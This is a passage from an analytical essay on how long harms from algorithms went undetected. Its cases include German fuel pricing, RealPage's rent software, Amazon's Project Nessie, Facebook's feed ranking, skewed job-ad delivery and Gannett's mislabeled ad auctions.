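Germany has one of the most detailed price records of any retail market, but has used it mainly to advise drivers. The Bundeskartellamt's *Jahresbericht 2021* (2022), the register's annual report, lists among its main findings that stations in each of eight cities changed prices at least 18 times a day on average. Its practical conclusion is that petrol is cheapest around 7 p.m. and most expensive just after 7 a.m. The report came out almost two years after the first draft of the fuel study.

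In 2026 the average was 22 price changes a day, according to *Aufsicht über die Kraftstoffpreise*, a note by the Bundestag's research service. This figure is not strictly comparable with the 6 to 9 changes a day in 2016–2018, because it covers different stations, but that difference alone probably doesn't explain such a large increase.

The annual report also shows that a simple price screen can easily mislead. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the gap between the pre-tax price of diesel and the price of crude oil grew by more than 40 cents a litre. The Bundeskartellamt bought data on refinery prices and found that most of the increase had probably arisen at the refineries, before the fuel reached any station. It declined to infer illegal conduct from the gap. The effect that Assad and colleagues attribute to software is less than a tenth as large, so a screen that tracked only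 the national gap could have missed it. They found it only by comparing thousands of local markets.

In its 2018 review, the economics ministry said the register had made merger inquiries much easier and possible infringements easier to spot. The review's summary mentions no infringement exposed by the data, and says that proof would need further evidence, such as wholesale prices. The ministry suggested discussing whether to collect those prices and sales volumes regularly. By 2022 the government planned to add volumes. Haucap and Loebert (2022), in *Erweiterte Meldepflicht für Tankstellen*, an opinion on the website of a fuel-industry association, objected that this would fundamentally change the register's role. In a sense they were right, because the register would have become a tool for analysing market power as well as a price guide.

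The price-comparison site benzinpreis.de complains in *Die große Benzinpreis-Täuschung* that the Bundeskartellamt waits for tips instead of monitoring its own data. It asks for automatic checks of the time stamps to catch stations that report price changes late. The site's business depends on prompt reports, but the request is modest. Late reports would also make the measured response times less accurate, and any test for pricing software relies on those times.

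Politicians returned to the subject when fuel prices rose sharply again in early 2026. A newsletter by Jürgen Hardt (2026), a member of parliament, lists the measures in a government package, including faster intervention by the Bundeskartellamt, a reversed burden of proof that makes dominant companies justify their prices, and better use of the register's data. None of these mentions software. Clark and Ershov had proposed two more direct steps. One was a census of stations' pricing programs, which would show whether neighbours had bought the same one. The other was to test programs in simulated markets before companies use them, and to flag any that punish a rival's price cut in order to keep prices high.

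A 2026 bill in the Bundestag would allow stations to raise prices only once a day, at noon. This would end most of the daily ups and downs, but stations could still cut prices at any time, and Assad and colleagues' evidence suggests that rivals' quick responses to cuts keep prices high. A station that cut its price at 1 p.m. and was matched five minutes later would have the lower margin for almost 23 hours, instead of the three in the example above. That could make undercutting even less attractive, but it could also make retaliation expensive for the rival, so the overall effect is hard to predict. The rule would also complicate monitoring, because every station would change its behaviour in the same week and a test for structural breaks would flag them all.

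## Lawsuits, leaks and press investigations

Economists studying German fuel prices could measure margins, but they never saw the pricing programs' code or the head offices' plans. RealPage, Amazon and Facebook had their own code and plans, and their staff understood much about the programs' effects years before the public did. In such cases the detection lag can be close to zero, because the owner knows the cause from the start. The delay that matters is the time between when someone in the organisation first notices the effects and when they are disclosed publicly.

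### How RealPage set rents

RealPage, a Texas software company, sells landlords programs that recommend a daily rent for each available flat. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, described one of these programs, YieldStar, in October 2022. RealPage had bought an early version from a large landlord, Camden Property Trust, and in 2004 it hired Jeffrey Roper to improve it. Roper had managed pricing at Alaska Airlines when the big US airlines began using common software to share planned fares before publishing them. Eight airlines, including Alaska, later settled price-fixing cases with the Justice Department.

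The new algorithm needed a lot of data, so Roper built a warehouse that drew on other products RealPage sold to landlords, such as the software their leasing managers used. The warehouse held the rents tenants had actually agreed to pay, while advertisements showed only asking prices. YieldStar estimates how much demand for each flat falls as the rent rises. It accounts for the number of bedrooms, how many flats in the building will soon be vacant and what nearby buildings charge. Landlords can't look up a particular rival's rents, but the recommendations they see depend partly on those rents. Former employees told ProPublica that landlords accepted as many as 90% of the recommendations.

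Leasing agents tend to cut the rent when a flat stands empty, and YieldStar was readier to hold out. After Camden adopted it, turnover among tenants rose by about 15 percentage points in 2006, and revenue grew by 7.4%. In 2017 RealPage's chief executive at the time, Steve Winn, told investors about a company with more than 40,000 flats that had tried to keep 97% or 98% of them occupied. With the software it ran at 95%, and its revenue rose by 3% to 4%. If all of that revenue was rent and nothing else changed, its rents must have risen by between

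1.03 × 97/95 − 1 = 5.2% and 1.04 × 98/95 − 1 = 7.3%

Winn was telling a success story to investors, so the typical client probably gained less.

### A shared adviser or programs reacting to each other

Only part of the rent increase was an interaction harm. That part came from a loop in which one landlord accepted a higher recommendation, the new lease entered the warehouse, and the recommendations for nearby buildings went up as well. The rest came from one program giving the same advice to many clients. YieldStar would have advised a landlord to hold out for more even if the neighbours' rents had stayed the same, as it advised Camden when few others had the software.

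Suppose the program raises each rent by *u* for its own reasons, and adds a fraction *k* of any rise at competing buildings. If every building nearby uses it, the total rise *R* satisfies

*R* = *u* + *kR*, so *R* = *u* / (1 − *k*)

With *u* at $50 a month and *k* at 0.3, rents go up by $71, of which $50 comes from the advice and $21 from the interaction. In general, the interaction's share of the increase is *k*. RealPage told ProPublica that its software puts a property's own supply and demand ahead of competitors' rents, which implies that *k* is small. But Nicole Lott, who managed a building near Dallas, recalled that when the building adopted YieldStar, the software found that similar ones charged more and pushed for such steep increases that leasing "slowed down to a crawl". Staff objected, and the landlord raised the rents more gradually.

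The calculation leaves out tenants, who compare prices, so one building's rents affect another's even when no program reads a rival's rents. A landlord holding out for a high rent takes much less risk if the owner next door is doing the same. Amanda Tolep, a Seattle tenant whose rent was about to go up by 33%, looked at several other buildings nearby, found similar prices and left the city. Roper complained of "idiots undervaluing" their flats and said that it cost the whole system. So *u* probably grows as more landlords take the same advice. Even so, YieldStar is better described as a shared adviser with some interaction through its data than as a set of independent programs reacting to one another.

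### What outsiders noticed before 2022

Tenants noticed odd prices without knowing the reason. Kaylee Hutchinson's landlord in Boston raised her rent days into the first pandemic lockdown, when people were leaving the city, and staff insisted that the market rate was 6.5% above what she was paying. A few weeks later she found a vacant flat in the same building advertised for less, and moved into it. She wondered whether an algorithm was the reason staff had been so inflexible. James Nelson, a retired bank examiner who had moved to Seattle in 2018, learned more by looking into who managed the city's large buildings. He found that many if not most of the bigger firms appeared to use pricing software, and that RealPage's name came up repeatedly.

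Regulators had looked at RealPage before either of them. In 2017 it bought its main competitor, a program called Lease Rent Options, whose developer had relied on public data partly to avoid suspicion of collusion. The Justice Department examined the deal for months and allowed it. The same year, Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), suggested replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". She argued that if Bob is not allowed to collect rivals' confidential prices and tell them all what to charge, a program is not allowed to either.

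The retrospective monitor test applies most naturally to the merger review. Winn said that RealPage priced 1.5 million flats and that the purchase would double this. The country had about 19 million flats in buildings of five or more, so the combined company would price some 16% of them, and Winn saw no worrying concentration. The share can be much higher in a single neighbourhood. ProPublica found that ten firms managed 70% of the 9,066 larger-building flats in one Seattle postcode in 2022. All ten used RealPage's pricing software in at least some of their buildings, so together they used it to price at most 70% of the postcode's larger-building flats. An alarm based on local shares might have gone off five years before ProPublica's report, and the merger's reviewers could have demanded the client lists. It would also have flagged places where the software had little effect on rents, because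 a high share isn't evidence of high rents.

The company's figures were public but ambiguous. RealPage's website promised that clients would "outperform the market 3% to 7%", and reported that the buildings of Greystar, the largest American property manager, had beaten their markets by 4.8% in a downturn. These figures compare clients with an average that includes them, so they can understate the software's effect on the market. If 70% of a neighbourhood's flats use the software and their rents rise by 5%, while rents for the other 30% follow with a rise of 3%, the average rise is 4.4%. Clients outperform by only 0.6 percentage points, although every tenant pays more. The figures can also overstate the effect. If the software only finds tenants willing to pay more, without affecting other landlords, clients can outperform by 5% while the market average hardly moves.

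ProPublica's comparisons don't establish how large the effect was either. At Fountain Court, a Seattle building whose owner used YieldStar, rents had risen 42% since 2012, against 33% for similar buildings downtown. Its rents therefore rose about 7% relative to theirs, but this is only one building, and its owner had announced the software in 2008, so it may have been in use before the comparison starts. ProPublica also found that large managers that used the software had more buildings in cities where rents were rising fast, but noted that they may prefer such cities. A housing shortage was raising rents at the same time. But a RealPage executive, asked in a promotional video what role the software had played in rent increases of up to 14.5%, answered, "I think it's driving it, quite honestly."

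By then, the pooled data had been in use for up to 18 years. A trade group thought the industry's use of pricing software had reached "critical mass" in about 2016, six years earlier. Very little of the evidence was secret. Executives had talked about it on earnings calls, in trade magazines and in advertisements, but tenants were unlikely to see them.

### The case against RealPage

The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in 2024 and announced a settlement on 24 November 2025. Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press that the company paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing. It agreed to stop using rivals' confidential data to recommend rents and, according to ProPublica, to stop running the market surveys that gathered such data. The department also required RealPage to accept a court-appointed monitor and help with the case against the landlords. MLex's *RealPage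 settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reported the court's approval on 18 May 2026, though its summary calls the approval preliminary. It also reported that RealPage may no longer train its models on active leases.

Two of the landlords, LivCor and Greystar, settled separately. LivCor's case ended around 1 July 2026, according to Mealey's *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (2026). The Colorado Attorney General's *LivCor Consent Judgment* (2026) contains no admission of liability. In February 2026, the government responded to public comments on a proposed judgment for Greystar, according to the docket in the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. RealPage, Inc*. Tenants have sought damages in separate class actions.

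Dirk Wakeham, who now runs RealPage, said in National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* that the company helps landlords make "informed, independent decisions". A critic in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* called the settlement a green light for algorithmic price-fixing. The settlement's effect on rents depends on how much the confidential data mattered. The program is still allowed to read advertised rents, so *k* falls only to the extent that advertisements are a worse guide than leases, and German petrol stations apparently softened competition using only public prices. The limits on data also don't stop the software from recommending that every client hold out for higher rents.

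### Project Nessie

Unlike RealPage's clients, who knew they were buying advice, the shops that Amazon's Project Nessie interacted with did not know it existed. The fullest account of the project is the Federal Trade Commission's lawsuit (2023), so what follows is an allegation, though much of it quotes or cites Amazon's own documents.

In the early 2010s Amazon began testing whether other online shops' pricing programs followed its price increases. It found that "in many cases competitors match us at the higher price". It then built a program to predict, for each product, how likely the cheapest rival was to follow an increase. Where the chance was good, Amazon raised its price. If the rival's program followed, both shops kept the higher price. If not, Amazon was temporarily more expensive than its rival, a risk it considered worthwhile if rivals followed at least 20% of the time.

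That threshold says something about the stakes. If a successful increase gains *g* and a failed one loses *l*, a success rate of 20% breaks even when

0.2 *g* = 0.8 *l*, so *g* = 4 *l*

If Amazon set the threshold at the break-even point, it expected each success to pay for four failures.

On this account, Nessie caused an interaction harm, even though Amazon planned it. If rivals' prices had not risen too, shoppers could have bought elsewhere and Amazon would have had little reason to keep its increase. Each rival's program matched Amazon's price, as its owner intended. The companies didn't have to agree to anything, so the case doesn't fit the usual law on price-fixing.

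The FTC gives both 2014 and 2015 as the year Amazon began using Nessie, and 2019 as the year it stopped. Amazon calculated that the program added more than $1 billion to its profits from 2016 to 2018, including $334 million in 2018. In April 2018, customers bought more than 8 million items at prices Nessie had set, for almost $194 million. If April was typical, customers spent about $2.3 billion at those prices that year, and about 14 cents of every dollar was extra profit.

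Customers lost more than Amazon gained. Suppose Amazon sells 100 copies of a $20 book at a profit of $4 each, then raises the price to $21 and sells 95. Its profit rises by $75, from $400 to $475, but the 95 buyers pay a total of $95 more. The FTC adds that the figure leaves out whatever people overpaid at the other shops.

Amazon therefore had a running estimate of the harm in its own accounts, where it was recorded as a gain. The FTC alleges that in 2017 executives ran Nessie more widely to help close a projected $450 million gap in operating profit. They also switched it off for Prime Day and the Christmas season because of "increased media focus and customer traffic". To make up for the holiday pause, they ran it in January 2017 on twice as many products as before. In January 2022 a senior executive, Doug Herrington, asked about turning on "our old friend Nessie, perhaps with some new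 targeting logic".

The pauses would have made Nessie hard to detect from outside, because they fell in the weeks when every shop changes its prices for sales. Amazon switched the program on and off at least eight times in five years, so rivals should have followed its increases in some weeks and not in others, but anyone tracking prices would have put the difference down to the season. Amazon also limited the number of products Nessie covered and rotated them. Rivals had better data, because their programs had logged every price they followed. They could have found the pattern by counting how often they raised a price straight after Amazon did, though the count would have included many ordinary increases unrelated to Nessie. But they had no motive to complain, since they were selling at the higher price too.

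Search Engine Land's *Amazon's 'secret ad pricing scheme' revealed in previously redacted documents* quotes Amazon's response that the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes this tool". According to Amazon spokesman Tim Doyle, Nessie was meant to stop price matching from driving prices unsustainably low. He said it ran on some products for a few years, did not work as intended and was abandoned.

Amazon's explanation is more plausible than it may sound, because two pricing programs can push a price down just as they pushed up the price of the fly book. If Amazon matches the lowest price and a rival's program always undercuts Amazon by 1%, the price falls by about 40% in fifty rounds. Raising the price to see whether the rival follows is a reasonable way to stop the fall. However, the FTC says Amazon used Nessie on products it was already selling at a profit, whereas Amazon's explanation requires that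 their prices were too low to last. A list of the products and their margins would largely settle this disagreement. Amazon's explanation also does not fit well with the $1 billion or with Herrington's question, which he asked roughly three years after Amazon had stopped using the program.

When the FTC sued Amazon in September 2023, its complaint named the Nessie program, but GeekWire reported that the description was almost entirely blacked out. The Wall Street Journal then published some details, and Fortune (2023) reported that a version of the complaint with most of the passages restored was released on 2 November. The public therefore learned of the practice eight or nine years after it began and four years after Amazon had stopped it. There was no detection lag inside Amazon, because its staff had identified the interaction before they built a program to exploit it.

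Amazon (2024) asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that no court had ever decided for itself that conduct could be an unfair method of competition even if it was lawful under the main antitrust statute. On 30 September 2024, the U.S. District Court (2024) in Seattle refused to dismiss the federal claims, which GeekWire confirmed included the one about Nessie. The law firm BCLP called it the first such standalone claim to survive in a federal court in over 40 years. The think tank ITIF (2024) criticised the judge for demanding too little of the plaintiffs. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss has to assume that the alleged facts are true, so the ruling is not evidence of what Nessie did.

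Judge John Chun will hear the FTC's antitrust case against Amazon without a jury. MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027* (2025) gives 29 March 2027 as the start date. The news site El-Balad reports that the two sides filed their latest pretrial answers on 25 November 2026. The trial may be delayed again. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes an argument over whether delays to a California case against Amazon should also delay the FTC trial.

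### Facebook's 2018 change to the feed

In January 2018 Facebook changed how it ranked posts in its News Feed. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said the change was meant to help people interact with friends and family instead of passively watching videos. Drawing on internal documents, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that the company was also worried about a fall in comments and other activity. It measured success with a score for "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a significant comment 30, with multipliers for how close the people were. Ten people arguing in the comments could therefore earn a post more points than 250 people liking it.

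The warnings began within months, when Facebook repeatedly surveyed its users in the summer of 2018 and many felt that their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official about a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race, while other material did poorly. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of the year, so it stood to gain from another change, but Facebook's data scientists took the complaint seriously and repeated it in a memo.

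By April 2019 the company's researchers had identified the mechanism. They reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated that its own posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative after the ranking change, and attributed the shift to the algorithm. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks got the most engagement. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but this is weaker evidence because the count starts with the Catalan crisis of autumn 2017, before the ranking changed.

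Most of those who adapted were people, not programs, so this isn't strictly an interaction harm, but it has the same structure. If every publisher had kept posting as before, the new ranking would have spread existing angry posts, but the Polish party wouldn't have written new ones. Tests on a fixed collection of old posts would have missed the damage from the new posts.

Facebook's staff proposed remedies, including removing a boost for posts that the algorithm predicted would set off long chains of comments and reshares. In the spring of 2020 Facebook did this for civic and health topics, where the change had reduced false content in early tests. When Anna Stepanov, who led the team, proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea. But she wrote to colleagues afterwards, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." MSI was the score that had caused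 the trouble. Facebook didn't announce wider tests of a similar remedy, for political content, until August 2021.

The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (May 2020) had given an earlier warning. The details came out in September 2021, from documents that a former Facebook employee, Frances Haugen, had copied. That was three years and eight months after the change and about three years after the first user surveys. The detection lag was only fifteen months if measured from the change to the April 2019 report.

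Facebook denied that the change explained much. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," said its spokesman Andy Stone, who pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, said people will find ways to exploit any such optimisation and that the company had a team to deal with this. Neither reply contradicts the narrower finding that parties and publishers had become more negative to suit the algorithm. That finding does not show that the voters who read their posts became more divided.

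The 2018 surveys came early enough to serve as a warning, and they reached people with the power to act. But users often dislike a redesign at first, so relying on bad surveys alone would probably cause many false alarms. Peretti's email and the parties' complaints made the warning specific, and they had reached the company by April 2019 at the latest.

### The ranking fault of 2021–22

The company found a second problem with the feed much sooner. Facebook demotes some posts, leaving them up but showing them to fewer people. In October 2021 its engineers saw a surge of misinformation in the feed. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022) reported, based on an internal document, that posts by repeat offenders, which the system should have demoted, were getting up to 30% more views. The system had also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian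 state media.

The engineers couldn't find the cause at first. The surge faded after a few weeks and then came back several times, until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022. The fault had been in the software since 2019 but had no noticeable effect before the surge. The Verge made the fault public twenty days after the repair.

Judging by the published accounts, this was an ordinary fault in one company's system, not a harm caused by systems interacting. Its size is disputed. The internal report said that up to half of all News Feed views had been exposed to "potential" risks. That figure is an upper limit on exposure, not a count of harmful posts people saw. Meta, Facebook's parent company, acknowledged five episodes with "small, temporary increases to internal metrics" and told TechHQ that The Verge had "vastly overstated" the fault.

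| Case | Internal measure of the harm | Who received it | First notice inside | Disclosure outside | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealPage | Clients' revenue and turnover | Landlords, investors | 2006 | October 2022 | about 16 years |
| Project Nessie | Added profit | Amazon executives | before launch in 2014 or 2015 | November 2023 | at least 8 years |
| Facebook's 2018 ranking | User surveys, complaints from parties and publishers | Data scientists, later Zuckerberg | summer 2018 | September 2021 | about 3 years |
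| Facebook's ranking fault | Views of demoted posts | Engineers | October 2021 | March 2022 | under 6 months |

How recipients interpreted the measures explains much of the difference. A measure is of little use as an internal warning if it is also someone's target. More views for demoted posts were a failure by Facebook's own standards, and its engineers treated them as a high-priority incident. Higher rents and Nessie's added profit were what the programs existed to produce. The 2018 ranking had mixed results, because the surveys were bad news but the comments that came with them were good.

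### What the documents leave out

Four cases are too few to prove this, and they are not a random sample. Each came to light because a prosecutor, a leaker or a reporter wanted to show that something was wrong. Such cases would rarely include companies that noticed a similar harm and quietly stopped it, or companies whose staff kept nothing in writing.

The documents within each case are selected too, because a memo is worth leaking only if the damage it predicted happened. Suppose Facebook's staff wrote a worried memo about each of 40 changes to the feed, and two of those changes did serious harm. A reader who saw only the memos about those two changes would think that the warnings were reliable and that the managers ignored the obvious, even though 38 of the 40 warnings were false alarms. The retrospective monitor test needs the false alarm rate, which leaks almost never provide.

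Lawsuits also leave gaps in the record. The FTC's complaint quotes Herrington's question about Nessie but may leave out the reply. Some of the record may also be gone. Rosenblatt reported in the Seattle Times that the FTC alleges Amazon executives destroyed two years of messages the agency had requested. Reporters usually have interests too. Hagey and Horwitz disclosed that Facebook pays the Journal's owner, News Corp, for news.

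Documents of this kind are much better evidence of what people knew and when than of how large the harm was. Amazon's estimate of Nessie's profits is the best figure in any of these cases, and even that came from the company's own model of what it would have earned without Nessie. If the case goes to trial, Amazon can introduce the documents that the FTC left out, and the judge will have to choose between two explanations of the program. RealPage avoided such a trial in the federal case by settling.

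## Outside tests of advertising and recommender systems

Internal documents exposed RealPage, Amazon and Facebook, but outsiders without such documents can test a system by using it. They can buy an advert and see who receives it, read the messages a browser sends when a page opens, or set up an account and note what a site recommends. Such tests cost little, and the tester can choose what to vary, which isn't possible with a leaked memo. However, the tests rarely show when a harm began.

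### A careers advert that fewer women saw

Anja Lambrecht of London Business School and Catherine Tucker of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote a gender-neutral advert for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They paid to run it on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and Google's advertising network. Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men* reports that the Facebook campaign covered 191 countries and that men saw the advert 20% more often than women. According to the Lazaridis Institute's *Can an advertising algorithm lead to gender-based discrimination?*, the gap was wider among young people starting their careers.

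Lambrecht and Tucker ruled out several explanations for why fewer women than men saw the advert. On almost every platform, women who saw it were more likely than men to click on it, so they were not less interested. Women did not use social media less, and the programs had not learned local prejudices from users' behaviour in each country. The remaining explanation was that adverts cost more to show to women, especially those aged 25 to 34, because women make more household purchases and advertisers compete harder to reach them.

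A program that buys the cheapest clicks can show an advert to men more often than to women even when the prices are nearly equal. It stops buying women's clicks as soon as they cost noticeably more than men's, which keeps the two prices close while the difference in views grows. On Google, the advert cost 19 cents for a man and 20 for a woman, yet men saw it 38,000 times and women about 29,000. These must be prices per click, because all 67,000 views cost $181.

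On Twitter, women saw the advert 66,000 times and men 52,000 times, even though each view by a woman cost about 17% more, so a higher price doesn't always mean a smaller audience.

### How rival bids skew an audience

Suppose equal numbers of men and women use a site, which auctions each chance to show an advert. For men, the highest rival bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $10 per thousand views. Sellers of household goods bid $2 more for women, so the range for women is $2 to $12. If the careers advertiser bids $4, it wins 40% of the auctions for men and 20% of those for women, so men make up two thirds of its audience. At $8 it wins 80% and 60%, and men make up 57%. At $12 it wins every auction, and the audience is evenly split.

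No advertiser here wants to hide the job from women. The household sellers want customers, and the careers program is set up to buy cheap views. Without the extra $2, the careers advert would reach both sexes equally, so neither side produces the skew alone. But this is a weak kind of interaction harm, and a strict reading of the definition would exclude it, because only the careers program has to respond to anything. The skew would remain even if the household sellers left their bids unchanged for a year.

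Tucker told Scientific American that spending more would bring in more women but would not change their share of the audience. In the example, this is true if the advertiser runs the $4 campaign for longer, but false if it raises the bid.

### Separating the auction from Facebook's predictions

In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested how an advert's budget affects who sees it. They ran the same advert on Facebook with daily budgets from $1 to $50 and let Facebook place the bids. Men made up over 55% of the audience at very low budgets and under 45% at high ones. A charity advertising jobs on a tight budget would therefore reach a smaller share of women than it would with a larger budget, without knowing it.

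Facebook's auction considers both the bid and a score for each advert, based on how likely people are to respond and how interested Facebook expects a particular user to be. To isolate the effect of these predictions, Ali and colleagues kept the budget, intended audience and time of day the same and changed only the advert. All versions then faced the same competition, so any difference in who saw them had to come from Facebook's software.

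An advert for bodybuilding went to an audience that was over 75% men, and one for cosmetics to an audience that was over 90% women. Nearly all of this difference came from the pictures. With the pictures and text removed, the audiences were 48% and 40% men, respectively. When the researchers swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours, the gender balance of the audiences almost reversed within an hour, although men and women were clicking at much the same rates as before.

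The researchers then tested whether Facebook's software classifies the pictures itself or only learns quickly from the first clicks. They made pictures that were 98% transparent, so users saw a white square but the original image was still in the file. Among all US users, the invisible "masculine" pictures reached an audience that was 58% men, while the audience for the "feminine" ones was 44% men. Users couldn't have reacted to a difference they couldn't see, so the software must have classified the pictures itself.

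The last tests used realistic adverts for eleven kinds of job, each with five different pictures. Facebook does not report users' race, so the researchers used North Carolina voter records, which do list race. They uploaded a list of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others, so that the place where an advert appeared indicated the viewer's race. About 10% of the views fell outside those areas and could not be counted. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs.

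Changing the budget moved the share of men by a little over ten percentage points, while changing the job moved it by about 75. One company's program therefore caused most of the skew, and it would steer adverts this way even if every advertiser valued men and women equally. These figures come from the researchers' own adverts, which cost about $8,500 in total, and real employers' adverts may be less skewed.

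Nobody has established when the problem began, so we can't calculate how long it went undetected. Facebook gave every advertiser a breakdown of its audience by gender, but an employer who saw that 60% of viewers were men could not tell from that alone whether the cause was the picture, the price or the mix of people online that day. Ali and colleagues could tell because they ran several adverts side by side.

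### What changed after legal action

Regulators first focused on how advertisers chose their audiences. To settle several lawsuits in 2019, Facebook stopped letting advertisers select people by age, gender or postcode for adverts about housing, jobs or credit. The US housing department had also sued, and Facebook replied that the department had "no evidence" that the delivery of adverts contributed to discrimination.

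Ali and colleagues warned that limits on targeting would not affect delivery and might make it matter more, because larger audiences give the software more people to choose from. Their figures support this. With the invisible pictures, the gap between the two audiences was about 4 percentage points when the advert could go to a few hundred thousand people, and 14 when it could go to the whole country. The limits also ruled out Tucker's simple remedy of running separate campaigns for men and women, each with its own budget.

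In June 2022, the US Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, over how it delivered housing adverts, and settled at once. Meta agreed to build a system that compares the people who have seen a housing advert with the people who were eligible to see it, and adjusts delivery when the make-up of the two groups differs too much. The targets agreed in January 2023 required that, by the end of that year, the difference by sex be no more than 10% for about 92% of the adverts covered, and the difference by estimated race be no more than 10% for 81%.

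This monitor has two advantages over an outside test. Meta knows both audiences for every advert, so it does not need a second advert for comparison. The check also works whether the skew comes from rivals' bids or from Meta's predictions. If it covered all adverts, it would raise false alarms constantly, since few people mind that mostly women see cosmetics adverts. False alarms are a small problem for housing adverts, where a skew is already a possible harm under the law.

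### Gannett's wrong addresses

For nine months from 25 May 2021, Gannett's web pages misled advertisers by sending out descriptions of other Gannett pages. Gannett, which published USA Today and hundreds of local American papers, sold much of its advertising space through automated auctions. When a reader opens an article, the page sends its address, topic and other details to several advertising exchanges. Buyers' programs use these details to decide what to bid, and many brands set their programs to avoid subjects such as war.

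Adalytics, a firm that analyses where adverts appear, examined over 1,600 page views from web archives and other public sources for *Marketers & ad tech companies should regularly audit log files*. The auction listings for the ad space never gave the right page, and in 86% of cases they also gave the wrong website. In one case, ad space on a USA Today report about the White House press secretary's Covid test was listed as being on a 2019 article about high-school football.

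Braedon Vickers, an independent researcher from New Zealand, noticed the mismatch in September 2021 while reading the messages that a browser sends to the exchanges, according to MediaPost's *Gannett Spoofed Advertisers For 9 Months, Researchers Say*. Gannett corrected the fault on 4 March 2022, and The Wall Street Journal made it public a few days later. Gannett said it had discovered the problem independently, blamed a caching error made while changing how it passed data to exchanges, and estimated that less than $10 million in revenue was potentially affected. The fault lasted 283 days before Gannett corrected it, and Vickers had noticed the mismatch in less than half that time.

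Some people in the ad industry suspected fraud, since passing off one website as another is a common trick. Krzysztof Franaszek, the founder of Adalytics, told Editor & Publisher (*Gannett cites human error as cause of ad-exchange misrepresentations*) that he could find no way for Gannett to gain. Sometimes a page about school football was described as being about the war in Syria, which would have driven ad buyers away.

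This was an ordinary fault, because Gannett's pages would have carried wrong descriptions whatever the buyers' programs did. Those programs spread the effects by bidding without checking the descriptions. The case is most useful as a test of monitoring, because so many companies were paid to watch for problems.

### Why the verification services missed it

Advertisers hire verification companies to check that real people see their adverts on the right sites. Integral Ad Science, one of the largest, had a script on every Gannett page that could read the true address. It also had tags inside many of the adverts, which received the address given in the auction. Adalytics, which sells this kind of audit and so has an interest in the claim, points out that comparing the two addresses would have revealed the error. The messages it published do contain both. Three other verification companies received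 similar data. AdMonsters' *Is Ad Tech Shifty Business?* (2022) puts the number of advertising-technology firms that could have detected the error at 15 or more.

They missed it partly because they were looking for a different scheme. An interviewee in MarTech's *Is there any incentive to crack down on programmatic ad fraud?* explains that a typical fraudster runs a worthless site, fills it with automated visitors and calls it USA Today. In Gannett's case, the readers and both newspapers were real. The industry's main defence against false names is a public file in which each site lists the companies allowed to sell its space. Checking that file would presumably have revealed nothing wrong, because Gannett was entitled to sell space on all its own sites.

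Human, a fraud-detection company, said its software had detected the mismatch but had not classified it as fraud, so nobody told the clients. Pixalate showed the mismatch on a dashboard but sent alerts only to clients who had asked for them. As with Knight Capital's emails, the signals came early enough to be useful, but nobody who received them was responsible for acting on them.

It is easy to check in retrospect whether a monitor would have caught this. The monitor would compare the website named in the auction with the website where each advert loaded, and count the mismatches for each publisher. If 86% of adverts carried the wrong name, the chance that the first five were all correct would be about 1 in 19,000. Several exchanges took the address from a more reliable source, so a buyer who used many exchanges would see a lower mismatch rate, but a day's records would still have been more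 than enough to reveal the problem.

The alarm's threshold matters more than its speed. It has to allow some mismatches, because redirects and mobile versions of sites can produce harmless ones. The Media Rating Council, which accredits verification companies, regards invalid traffic as material when it reaches 5% of a campaign. If Gannett's papers supplied 2% of a campaign's adverts, even an 86% error rate there would affect only 1.7% of the whole, too little for anyone to look further. The same error would be obvious if mismatches were counted separately for each publisher.

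Publishers can also run their own tests. Digiday's *News UK finds high levels of domain spoofing* describes how News UK, which owns The Sun and The Times, switched off all automated advertising sales from 3 to 5 a.m. one December night. Any ad space still on sale under those names had to be fake, and buyers' programs were making 2.9 million bids an hour for it. News UK was looking for fraud, but the test would have worked at Gannett too. If one of Gannett's local papers had stopped selling ad space for two hours, its sister sites would have kept offering space under that paper's name.

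The industry was slow to learn from the case. Integral Ad Science said it was considering alerts for mismatched addresses, though AdMonsters reported this as a commitment. Two years later, Adalytics found that some auctions had offered space on a little-known, advert-heavy section of Forbes's website as space on the main site. AdExchanger's *Why Does Ad Tech Still Fail To Spot* reports that a large buying platform had blocked that section for years but still bought adverts there, because its block relied on the address given in the auction. The head of the Media Rating Council said accredited tools should have caught this. Forbes and its supplier said the wrong address affected about 1% of the adverts sold on the section, while one media buyer found it in about 20% of their agency's purchases from Forbes that year.

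### Children's videos on YouTube

Anyone watching YouTube with a small child could see its problem with children's videos. In November 2017, the writer and artist Bridle (2017) described vast numbers of strange and sometimes violent videos aimed at very young children in the essay *Something Is Wrong On the Internet*. Many copied well-known cartoons. In the version that The Daily Dot published, Bridle reported that a search for "Peppa Pig" produced about 10.4 million results, including one on the first page from an unverified channel that was hard to tell from the official one.

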